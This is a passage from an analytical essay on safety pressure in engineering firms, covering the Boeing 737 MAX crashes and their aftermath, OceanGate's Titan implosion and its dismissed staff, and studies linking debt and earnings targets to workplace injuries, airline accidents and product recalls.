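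The survey recorded people's perceptions and does not show how often anyone signed against their own judgement. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. John Hamilton, then its chief engineer, said Boeing trained managers in how to treat representatives and that the FAA had audited its follow-up. But a representative who knows where to complain can still decide not to, especially if the complaint goes to his employer.

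### An aircraft that needed no simulator training

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It updated the 737, a design first certified in 1967, and told airlines that their existing 737 pilots would need only computer-based training, known as Level B. Simulator sessions would have cost the airlines much more. Boeing's 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines obliged it to cut the price by $1 million an aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 150, so an engineer who proposed a change that might require simulator training was putting $150 million at risk on that contract alone.

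The schedule was also tight. Managers put countdown clocks in the conference room where they reviewed the programme. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the clocks were "an excitement generator", but he also said that one of its mantras was "the value of a day".

The MAX's larger engines made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

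Boeing had several warnings about MCAS before the MAX entered service:

- In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines, because it believed the regulations did not require it to.
- In 2013 employees decided to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because presenting it as new might have meant more certification work and more training.
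- In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft, without repeating several earlier tests.
- In June 2016 engineers asked what a faulty sensor would do to MCAS, and whether pilots could cope if it kept activating. Colleagues largely dismissed the questions or did not deal with them properly.

Boeing's aim of avoiding simulator training best explains the 2013 decision. It explains the use of a single sensor less well, because that was also a technical mistake, based on the engineers' assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because anyone who questioned that assumption was also questioning whether pilots could do without simulator training.

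Boeing maintained after the first crash that it had complied with the FAA's regulations, and a draft FAA review of February 2019 agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote its report, took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate. Boeing later conceded more. In a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (A jury acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.)

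### Curtis Ewbank's proposals

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who worked on cockpit systems, wanted the MAX to have "synthetic airspeed", which Boeing's 787 already had. An aircraft normally calculates its speed from air pressure measured by small tubes on its nose. Synthetic airspeed is a separate estimate based on satellite data, the wind and the aircraft's angle. It gives pilots a speed reading if the tubes fail, and can help reveal a faulty angle sensor.

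In February 2013 a technical pilot warned in an email that making the system standard would drastically change an emergency checklist and probably jeopardise Level B training. A March 2014 Boeing document nevertheless recommended the system for the 737, as one of eight changes to prevent pilots from losing control. It noted that the 737 was the only Boeing model with no way to replace false air data on the pilots' displays. False data could also set off warnings that the pilots could not silence.

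In an internal complaint he later filed at Boeing, Ewbank said managers had rejected the idea three times because of its cost and its possible effect on training. He attributed the final decision to Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer. Ewbank also wrote to a Senate committee that his manager had told him in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

Ewbank had no authority to halt anything. Since the regulations did not require synthetic airspeed, nobody had to sign a statement that the MAX was safe without it, so no representative could object by refusing to sign. An engineer who wanted to add a feature had to justify it. Leverkuhn said he had not known of the proposal, but that Boeing sometimes rejected changes because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft did not need them. Every manufacturer has to reject some safety features to finish an aircraft,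 but in this case part of the cost came from a promise Boeing had made to its customers.

He filed the complaint in 2019, after both crashes, and wrote that fear of retaliation was high despite official assurances. It is uncertain whether synthetic airspeed would have saved either flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought it might have given the pilots in Indonesia another clue that a sensor had failed, but the pilots in Ethiopia worked that out without it and still crashed.

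### Ed Pierson's request to stop the line

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing assembles the 737. In June 2018 the factory was raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52, parts were arriving late, and 38 unfinished aircraft stood outside. On 9 June he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, to say that the workers were exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading them to bypass established procedures. He recommended shutting down the line until the workers had finished the aircraft outside.

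Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule and that he was trying to make sure people took time off. Pierson waited more than five weeks for a meeting. He testified that he told Campbell the military would stop in such conditions, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

Campbell would have had a lot to explain if he had stopped the line. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a week's output at the new rate was worth roughly $140 million to $180 million in profit. A pause would have delayed most of this profit, not eliminated it, but Boeing had told investors that production would rise. When other workers asked for a pause that summer, managers reportedly said it was impossible because of suppliers, airlines and the share price.

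Pierson retired early in August, out of frustration. By early September, the factory was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule. After the crash in Indonesia he wrote to Muilenburg, Boeing's lawyers and every member of its board. One of the lawyers discussed his concerns with him, but the board never replied. Muilenburg later told Congress that Pierson had raised "some good concerns" and that Boeing had added quality checks in the factory, but confirmed that it had not reduced the production rate. Boeing stopped the line in January 2020, mainly because it had about 400 aircraft in storage that it could not deliver.

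The FAA was also slow to follow up. Pierson first wrote to the agency after the second crash, and FAA officials interviewed him only after members of Congress publicly pressed them to.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash. A production pause in June 2018 would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the aircraft would have left the factory with the same software. But his concern about the factory was well founded, because when Boeing inspected its stored aircraft in 2020, it found rags, tools and other debris in about half of them.

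Toyota's assembly workers had their cord, but Pierson, a senior manager with 30 years' experience of aviation safety, could only ask.

### Between the crashes

The day before the crash in Indonesia, another crew survived an MCAS failure on the same aircraft. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the others to switch off power to the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS was moving. The next day's pilots did not know this. On their flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people.

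Eight days later, the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to respond. It had already decided that Boeing would have to change MCAS, and it then estimated that the MAX would otherwise have 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The forecast of 15 accidents implied a small risk in the short term. If 5,000 aircraft each flew for 30 years, that would mean one accident for every 10,000 years of service. At that rate, even if all 387 MAX aircraft that existed by March 2019 had been flying since the first crash four and a half months earlier, the chance of a second crash in that time would have been about 1.4%. An official who believed the forecast could reasonably have thought it safe to wait a few months for new software.

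But the forecast depended heavily on how well pilots would respond. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told investigators that he had not known about the test pilot's ten-second response, and defended relying on pilots as "part of the system". In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots should only have to read about the changes to MCAS. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned Boeing that it was proceeding "at risk". Nine days later a sensor failed on a second 737 MAX, in Ethiopia, and the crash killed 157 people.

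The inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the crashes were in line with its own process for assessing risk, HSToday reported.

### The grounding of March 2019

| 2019 | Other countries | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China becomes the first country to ground the MAX | Says the aircraft may keep flying |
| 12 March | Britain, France, Germany, Australia, Singapore and others ground it | Says at 6:10 p.m. that it has "no basis" for grounding |
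| 13 March | Canada grounds it | Grounds it at 3 p.m. |

China's regulator acted because two new aircraft of the same model had crashed within five months, both soon after take-off. Nobody yet had data from the second aircraft's flight recorders. Elwell said on 12 March that no other regulator had given the FAA data that would justify a grounding, and he was probably right.

The next morning, improved satellite data gave a better picture of the aircraft's path, and Pasztor arranged an urgent call with Bahrami. On the call, Boeing showed him the traces of the two flights laid over each other. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage which showed that the wing flaps were up, as they must be for MCAS to activate. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and told him they had to ground the fleet.

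The FAA would not ground the MAX without evidence that it was unsafe, whereas China wanted evidence of its safety before letting it fly. Waiting for data is usually sensible, since most crashes have nothing to do with the aircraft's design. But the FAA knew more about MCAS than the regulators who acted sooner. It had already decided that the software needed changing, and Boeing had not yet changed it. The second crash also gave the FAA good reason to doubt its forecast, under which another crash so soon was very unlikely.

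The FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash did far more harm than its three-day delay in grounding the aircraft after the second, during which no MAX crashed.

The FAA had the authority to return the MAX to service and kept it grounded until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS so that it used both sensors and could not activate repeatedly. The company also recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot, which it had spent years trying to avoid. By January 2020 Boeing had put the cost of the crisis at $19 billion. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the grounding, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

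### The 2020 act and the expert panel

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, made it illegal for a manufacturer's employees to interfere with an authorised representative's work for the FAA. Interference includes harassment, threats and giving a representative duties that conflict with that work. The act also lets representatives speak to the FAA directly and requires the agency to approve their appointment and assign them advisers from its own staff.

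These rules deal with much of what Boeing's representatives had complained about in 2016. They would have done little for Ewbank or Pierson, because neither was trying to withhold a sign-off. (Laws that protect whistleblowers in general come later.)

The act also set up a panel of experts, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA, leaving fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through representatives' pay and through the rankings that decide who is laid off first. This is a serious weakness, because a manager can give someone a small pay rise without admitting the reason.

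### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a "door plug", which fills the space for an exit the airline does not need. The pilots landed safely, and nobody died.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Renton had removed the plug so that others could repair rivets, and then put it back without the bolts. Nobody had recorded the removal. A record would have led to an inspection, and an inspector could then have refused to approve the plug. Pierson had warned about this sort of lapse at the same factory in 2018.

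This time the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. The decision was easier than in 2019 because inspecting a plug takes hours, while redesigning software takes many months. Later that month the agency also stopped Boeing from raising MAX production above 38 a month, a limit that stayed in place until October 2025, when the FAA allowed 42. Pierson had asked Boeing to do roughly the same thing itself, by slowing the factory until it could work properly.

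The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving these issues were not effective either.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised representative to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the representative had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. Boeing said it regretted the door-plug accident and was working to improve its safety culture.

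This case is partly encouraging because a representative judged an aircraft unfit and the FAA found out about the pressure. But the pressure came, at the earliest, almost three years after Congress had banned such interference. The proposed fine covered hundreds of other violations as well, and the FAA said it was the most the law allowed. It was about a quarter of Boeing's profit on a single MAX, by Moody's estimate. A fine of that size gives managers little reason to accept a late delivery.

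### Boeing's authority in 2026

After the crashes, the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. It began to return some of this work to Boeing in September 2025. According to Walsh (2026) in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, it restored Boeing's full authority in July 2026 after an eight-month safety review. Boeing's employees can again approve every 737 MAX and 787 before delivery, ABC 10 News San Diego reported in *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026).

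On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest version. Boeing had 1,555 orders for it, more than 30% of its undelivered MAX orders, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The aircraft was about six years late. Even so, the FAA had paused certification in late September because of a software fault, according to Asianet Newsable's *FAA Clears Boeing's MAX 10 After Long Wait*. It then decided that the fault was not a safety concern and that Boeing did not have to fix it before certification. Some airlines had reportedly said they would not accept aircraft with that software.

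The 2020 act required any airliner certified after December 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Boeing's chief executive at the time, David Calhoun, said the company might cancel the MAX 10 if it had to comply. Congress then exempted the aircraft, on condition that Boeing made other improvements to the MAX. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) described the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified "to the full extent" of the act, but this exemption qualifies that claim.

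Those improvements are a system for dealing with false readings from the angle sensors and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must install them on existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. In March 2014, three years before the first MAX carried passengers, Boeing's engineers described the problem of false data and warnings that pilots could not silence.

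## OceanGate's Titan: dismissal of those who refused

Boeing needed a regulator's approval before it could sell an airliner, but OceanGate, a small company near Seattle, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible that no regulator had approved. On 18 June 2023 the submersible, Titan, imploded about 3,350 metres down in the North Atlantic, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive. Rush had dismissed two of his senior staff years earlier after they told him that Titan was not fit to dive.

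The U.S. Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) each investigated the loss of the Titan. The fullest account is the Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), which called the deaths preventable.

### A hull that nobody else had checked

The pressure hulls of deep-diving submersibles are usually steel or titanium. Titan's was a carbon-fibre cylinder eight feet long and about five inches thick, glued at each end to titanium. Carbon fibre is light for its strength, but manufacturers build it up in layers, which can separate. This damage, called delamination, can grow unseen from one dive to the next.

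Careful owners have a submersible "classed", meaning an independent classification society checks its design and construction and inspects it in service. OceanGate knew the process because it had owned an older submersible that the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) classed. It never had Titan classed, and never registered it in any country.

Rush claimed that classification societies impeded innovation and that regulators were not up to his technical level. He also had a commercial reason to avoid them. The Coast Guard does not let the passenger submersibles it inspects go below 150 feet, and the Titanic lies at about 12,500 feet. In 2019 OceanGate enquired about registration in the Bahamas, which required submersibles to be classed, but did not pursue it. OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists", which the Coast Guard considered a way of disguising an illegal passenger service.

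OceanGate relied on sensors glued inside the hull rather than on outside checks. Some detected the sounds of carbon fibre under stress, and others measured strain, or how much the hull deformed. Rush set the alarm levels himself. Employees told investigators that a pilot was supposed to abandon a dive after 30 to 50 loud noises, but nobody ever abandoned one for that reason. In December 2018, Rush took the first Titan hull to 3,939 metres alone. OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering, although the log recorded 153 acoustic incidents per sensor.

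### David Lochridge's inspection

David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, joined OceanGate in 2016 as director of marine operations. The job made him responsible for the safety of crew and clients, but he told investigators that Rush and the engineering director largely sidelined him.

Lochridge inspected the first Titan as the engineers prepared to hand it over to his department. In his report of 18 January 2018, he listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and said OceanGate should not use Titan in trials until it had dealt with them. The next day, at a two-hour meeting that Rush recorded, he argued for more tests of the hull. Rush said the company had hired Lochridge for his conservative approach to safety, but that his judgement was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take".

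OceanGate dismissed Lochridge on 23 January. The letter said that he and Rush had reached an impasse over the hull and that "the only option was termination", but Rush could have overruled him and kept him on. Lochridge was formally responsible for safety but did not have the power to hold Titan back. Less than three weeks after dismissing him, OceanGate took Titan on its first crewed test dive, to three metres.

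OceanGate later took one precaution of the kind Lochridge wanted, lowering Titan to 4,000 metres with nobody inside in June 2018, before Rush went that deep himself. But a hull that survives one deep dive may be weaker for the next, and the company never worked out how many dives Titan's hull could survive.

### The complaint and the lawsuit

On 6 February 2018 Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, that OceanGate had punished him for raising safety concerns. An investigator emailed him the next day to arrange an interview, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *CG-004 OSHA- Emails and Attachments*. On 26 February the investigator emailed a Coast Guard official about the case, but that official no longer handled such complaints. Forensic examiners later concluded that the official never received the email.

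In March OceanGate asked Lochridge to drop the complaint and demanded $10,000 for legal costs, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. In June it sued him, claiming among other things that he had broken a confidentiality agreement by sharing information with OSHA. The investigator thought the lawsuit was "a big red flag", but he had a large backlog and never began investigating, even after both sides had sent him their evidence. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December, ten months after filing it, because he and his wife wanted the ordeal to end. OSHA listed the case as settled.

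Lochridge testified in 2024 that the tragedy might have been prevented if OSHA had tried to investigate (Fortune, 2024). The Coast Guard largely agreed, calling the lack of a timely investigation and the poor communication between the two agencies a missed opportunity. It said early action might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up its Titanic dives.

This is plausible but far from certain. OSHA had to decide whether OceanGate had retaliated against Lochridge, and a finding in his favour would not have grounded Titan. His report also concerned the first hull, which OceanGate later scrapped. The lost email probably mattered more, because the Coast Guard could have acted against the vessel itself. Titan made 26 dives in Washington State waters, where the Coast Guard had jurisdiction. The Coast Guard might still have done nothing, since it had few people who understood submersibles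 and its guidance on them dated from 1993.

In 2017 an OceanGate employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist told Rush that taking paying passengers to the Titanic would be illegal. The employee testified that Rush planned to operate in international waters and that Rush said he would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard ever confronted him. In 2018 more than 20 submersible specialists signed a letter urging Rush to follow established practice, but they had no power to make him do so. Titan's dives to the Titanic took place on the high seas, where the international safety guidelines for submersibles were voluntary.

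OSHA now sends seamen's complaints to a shared Coast Guard mailbox that duty staff monitor. The Coast Guard has also recommended a formal agreement on how to handle complaints that reveal a danger too urgent to wait for OSHA to finish its investigation.

### Tony Nissen's refusal

Tony Nissen, the engineering director, had a power that Lochridge lacked, because Rush wanted his approval before taking Titan to the Titanic. Lochridge said that Nissen had often met his concerns with hostility.

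In April 2019 Titan carried four people to 3,760 metres. One of them, who owned and piloted another submersible, heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull. He warned Rush by email that the noises suggested a worsening defect.

That spring Rush asked Nissen to approve the summer's Titanic expedition. Nissen refused because the hull seemed to be flexing too much and the monitoring system was giving warnings. He also declined to pilot Titan, telling Rush, "I'm not getting in it," according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Key employee who called Titan unsafe testifies before Coast Guard*. Nissen answered "100%" when asked whether there had been pressure to get Titan into the water.

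His refusal forced Rush to schedule more test dives. On 29 May a pilot inspecting Titan before a dive shone a light behind the inner lining and found a crack. It was about four feet long and reached a third of the way around the hull. Nissen said nobody could repair it safely. According to another manager, Rush wanted to grind the crack out, reassemble Titan and dive again within three weeks.

OceanGate told customers it had cancelled the expedition because its support ship had withdrawn. The ship had withdrawn, but the company did not mention the crack. In October, after tests in a pressure chamber, OceanGate reduced the hull's permitted depth to 3,000 metres, too shallow to reach the Titanic.

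OceanGate had already dismissed Nissen on 26 July, citing a restructuring after the cancellation. Nissen testified that Rush told him two board members thought Nissen should have known the hull would not work, that either Nissen or Rush had to go, and that "It's not going to be me."

Both the Coast Guard and Nissen connected his dismissal to his refusal. But his account also suggests that the board wanted somebody to blame for a failed hull, so the evidence of retaliation is less clear than in Lochridge's case. His refusal had delayed the expedition long enough for a pilot to find the crack. Allan McDonald's refusal to sign at Thiokol caused no such delay, because his superior signed instead.

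### The warning after Dive 80

OceanGate built a second carbon-fibre hull and began taking passengers to the Titanic in 2021. On 15 July 2022, during Dive 80, Titan caught briefly on the wreck. As it neared the surface, the people inside heard a loud bang.

The strain readings changed after that dive. An undamaged hull should deform by about the same amount whenever it reaches a given depth, so a lasting shift suggests the hull's structure has changed. OceanGate plotted strain against the time since the start of each dive, which hid the shift. A plot of strain against depth would have shown it much more clearly.

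The sounds were easier to interpret. The hull had grown quiet during the 2021 dives but became much noisier in 2022, and the dive log clearly showed the increase. Rush had often said that if a quiet hull became noisy again, the noise would give ample warning of danger.

Three of the eight acoustic sensors recorded nothing on the last dives of 2022, and the engineering director at the time said he had not known. A pattern is easier to find after an accident, but the missing data gave OceanGate more reason to stop, because it relied on the sensors instead of outside inspection. It completed the season's dives without a proper inspection of the hull.

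A contractor raised passengers' concerns about the bang and her own about navigation. A director told her that she had a bad attitude and said, "we're innovative and we're cowboys". OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended.

Nissen's successor left in early 2023 because he thought the company was compromising safety too much, and nobody replaced him. The Coast Guard concluded that Rush had left the job vacant so that nobody could block that year's expedition as Nissen had blocked the one in 2019. Rush may have had that motive, but OceanGate was also short of money. A new director might not have understood the strain data either, since the company lacked expertise in carbon-fibre structures, but he could have read the dive log and refused approval. With the job vacant, Rush made the decision alone.

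### One man in charge of everything

Rush was chief executive, chief pilot, secretary of the board and a leading investor. OceanGate's safety manual described a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who had held the post, and employees regarded Rush as the safety officer. A retired Coast Guard admiral on the board said Rush did not seek much input from board members.

The manual also let a "mission director" cancel any dive he thought unsafe, but the director reported to Rush. On a dive in July 2021, Titan's weights failed to release, and the mission director repeatedly ordered the crew to jettison the whole tray that held them. Rush overruled him because there was no spare tray and losing the one they had could have disrupted later dives. Rush proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours, until corrosion released a set of emergency weights. The crew eventually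 shed the weights without losing the tray.

OceanGate's finances made it harder to cancel dives. Passengers paid in advance, and OceanGate spent their fees on running costs, so a cancelled dive left it owing a trip or a refund. Between June 2022 and May 2023, Rush advanced the company $1.85 million, and in 2023 it asked staff to postpone their pay.

The shortage of money also affected the hull. Titan spent most of the winter of 2022–23 uncovered in a car park in Newfoundland, where water could freeze and thaw in any damaged layers. The Maritime Executive reported that the NTSB thought the winter could have worsened existing damage. OceanGate had not answered a quote of $1,750 for a cover. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) valued Titan and its launch equipment at about $4.2 million. OceanGate then chartered a cheaper support ship that had to tow Titan across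 the open sea, which made it almost impossible to inspect Titan between dives.

Unlike a manager who launches a product and stays at home, Rush would die if Titan failed, which should have made him cautious if he understood the danger. But he had told Lochridge in 2018 that diving in Titan was "one of the safest things I will ever do", the BBC reported. His willingness to dive probably reassured passengers, although it showed only that he believed the hull was safe.

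### Did the rules hold back innovation?

Rush's complaint about rules had some merit. Submersible operators told the Coast Guard that its 150-foot limit was stifling new passenger services and might encourage companies to evade the rules. A classification society might also have taken years to approve a carbon-fibre hull, and OceanGate could have run out of money first.

OceanGate skipped tests that any inventor would need to find out whether a new material, in this case carbon fibre, worked. Collier Aerospace, which analysed the second hull, wanted to test thick samples of the carbon fibre, but OceanGate decided this would cost too much. Collier calculated that the hull could withstand more than five times its operating pressure before buckling, but the calculation used material strengths that OceanGate had supplied and did not account for manufacturing defects or repeated dives. When Collier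 asked about damage from repeated dives, OceanGate replied that its acoustic sensors would detect it.

OceanGate tested the new hull in a pressure chamber after it was finished, then made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking passengers to the Titanic. It also counted the first hull's 49 dives in Titan's total, which made the new hull look far more proven than it was.

The NTSB blamed the implosion on an engineering process that "failed to establish the actual strength and durability" of the hull, as quoted by NDTV. It found that delamination had weakened the hull until part of it buckled. Titan's sensors, OceanGate's most original safety feature, had picked up signs of damage almost a year earlier, and no regulation had prevented the company from acting on those signs.

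Some of OceanGate's other shortcuts had nothing to do with innovation. Rush had the front dome fastened with four bolts instead of 18 because it was quicker. In 2021 the bolts sheared as the crew hauled Titan aboard its support ship, and the dome fell off.

Rush could not have dismissed a classification society's surveyors for disagreeing with him, though the society could have been wrong about carbon fibre. The Coast Guard recommended updating its 1993 guidance to explain how companies can certify unusual designs. It also proposed requiring US submersibles that carry anyone besides their owner to meet a recognised society's standards, which would still have allowed Rush to dive alone in an unproven hull.

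## Debt, profit targets and executive pay: studies across many firms

OceanGate was short of money when Titan imploded, but a single accident cannot show whether financial pressure generally makes firms less safe, because nobody knows what OceanGate would have done with more money. Economists and management researchers have therefore compared many firms. Most found more injuries, accidents or recalls at firms under pressure, though the differences are often modest. They did not measure whether engineers could halt a product.

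### Injuries near a profit target

Stock-market analysts forecast companies' profit per share, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it narrowly misses a forecast. eBay's shares dropped 22% when it missed by one cent, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), in which the accounting professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel summarise their own research.

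Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used injury records that American workplaces had sent to OSHA between 2002 and 2011. They compared firms that had met earnings forecasts, or beaten them by no more than two cents a share, with other firms, because the first group was the most likely to have strained to reach the forecast. About 1 employee in 24 in that group had a recorded injury each year, compared with 1 in 27 at the other firms, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjusting for other differences among the 868 firms, the researchers found a gap of between 5% and 15%.

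Heavier workloads seem to explain part of the increase in injuries at firms that had just met their forecasts. When output per employee rose by 10%, injuries rose by about 1% more at these firms than at the rest. Injuries also rose as these firms cut discretionary spending, which covers training and oversight. Companies do not publish what they spend on safety, so discretionary spending is only a rough measure of it.

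The main weakness is that firms were not randomly assigned to land just above a forecast. Some got there by luck, and a firm that manages its profits to the cent may be badly run in other ways. However, the link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries add more to insurance costs, and at firms with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. We would expect this pattern if managers were giving up safety to reach a target, because each condition makes that more expensive or harder to get away with.

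A newer paper by Seth Carnahan, MaryJane Rabier and Sarah McVay supports the link with different data. They compared worksites within the same company, state, industry and year, according to the Foster School of Business's *When Companies Scramble to Meet Earnings Targets, Who Pays the Price?* In years of earnings pressure, inspectors were 18% more likely than the baseline to find a safety violation or unpaid wages at sites where a quarter of frontline workers were non-white, and 54% more likely where 60% were. McVay attributes this to managers pushing hardest on people who are in no position to refuse. The figures combine safety and wage violations and cover only detected violations.

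### Does debt cause injuries?

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from about 25,000 workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. For an average workplace, with 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year, that is roughly one extra injury every 15 months.

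Indebted firms differ from others in many ways, and the researchers listed several that could produce this result without debt causing any injuries:

- Heavy machinery hurts people, and it also makes good collateral, so firms that own it can borrow more.
- Poor managers may both waste money and neglect safety.
- A fast-growing firm uses up cash and employs many inexperienced people.
- Injuries cost money, so they may cause the debt.

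Cohn and Wardlaw dealt with part of the problem by comparing each workplace with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything permanent about it, such as its type of machinery. They also found that injuries rose in the two years after debt did but were unrelated to the firm's later debt, which is evidence against injuries causing the borrowing. Managers who became careless about money and safety at the same time could still produce this pattern, and the researchers warned against treating it as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

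The researchers therefore looked for events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, for example, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave extra cash only to firms with foreign profits. The researchers paired these firms' workplaces with similar ones at firms without foreign profits, and measured how both groups' injury rates changed between 2002–03 and 2005–06. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a national trend towards safer work. Relative to the second group, the first group's injury rate fell by about 0.6 injuries per million hours worked, or roughly 2% of the average rate of about 25.

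They analysed two other events in much the same way. To compare the three, they estimated the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow for each. In the tax case, a change of that size was 3.6 times the windfall.

| Event | Firms affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Less certain when the researchers paired workplaces within the same industry |
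| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more with less cash | The two groups already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers (at their non-oil workplaces) | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 affected firms |

Each experiment has a different flaw, and the three events affected largely unrelated sets of firms. If cash had no direct effect, some hidden cause would have had to push injuries in the expected direction each time. A direct effect of cash is therefore the most likely explanation, though its size is uncertain.

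Malcolm Wardlaw described in The Safety Mag how firms short of cash end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". A bank notices a missed payment at once, whereas cancelling a training course may not hurt anybody for months. Lenders can also apply pressure directly. When a firm breaks a condition of its loan, its creditors gain power over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found more injuries and illnesses after creditors stepped in, and attributed the increase to cost-cutting. An engineer in such a firm may face pressure from creditors who have never seen the product and whom she will never meet.

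### Airline profits and accidents

Most workplace injuries are sprains, bruises and cuts, which are much less serious than the loss of a spacecraft or an airliner. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied more comparable events, the accidents of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She used a Poisson model, a standard method for analysing counts of rare events, to estimate how each airline's accident rate depended on its profit margin the year before. The model also accounted for the length of the airline's flights, its experience, and whether it flew abroad or in Alaska.

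An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is imprecise because accidents are so rare. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so better managers at some airlines probably don't fully explain it.

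The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. She suggested that the FAA may watch large airlines more closely, or that these airlines find it easier to raise money. Accident risk did not rise after the government deregulated the industry in 1978, although people had long worried that financial pressure would make flying more dangerous.

According to BYU, a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely.

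This conflicts with Rose's finding for financially weak airlines but fits Caskey and Ozel's, where firms that missed their forecasts also had fewer injuries than those that just met them. Being financially weak and being close to a target are different pressures, and a firm can face one without the other. A manager who is a cent short can still reach the target by postponing some maintenance, while one who is going to miss it by a wide margin gains nothing by doing so.

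### Debt, stock options and recalls

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To separate cause from correlation, the researchers used two events that had cut cash flow across whole industries, and they found more recalls at firms with more debt falling due when the financial crisis began. Industry-wide shocks are less convincing evidence than a tax holiday that helped some firms and not their neighbours, because they can change an industry's products and suppliers as well as its cash.

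Workload probably matters too. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* found more manufacturing-related recalls at North American car plants running closer to capacity.

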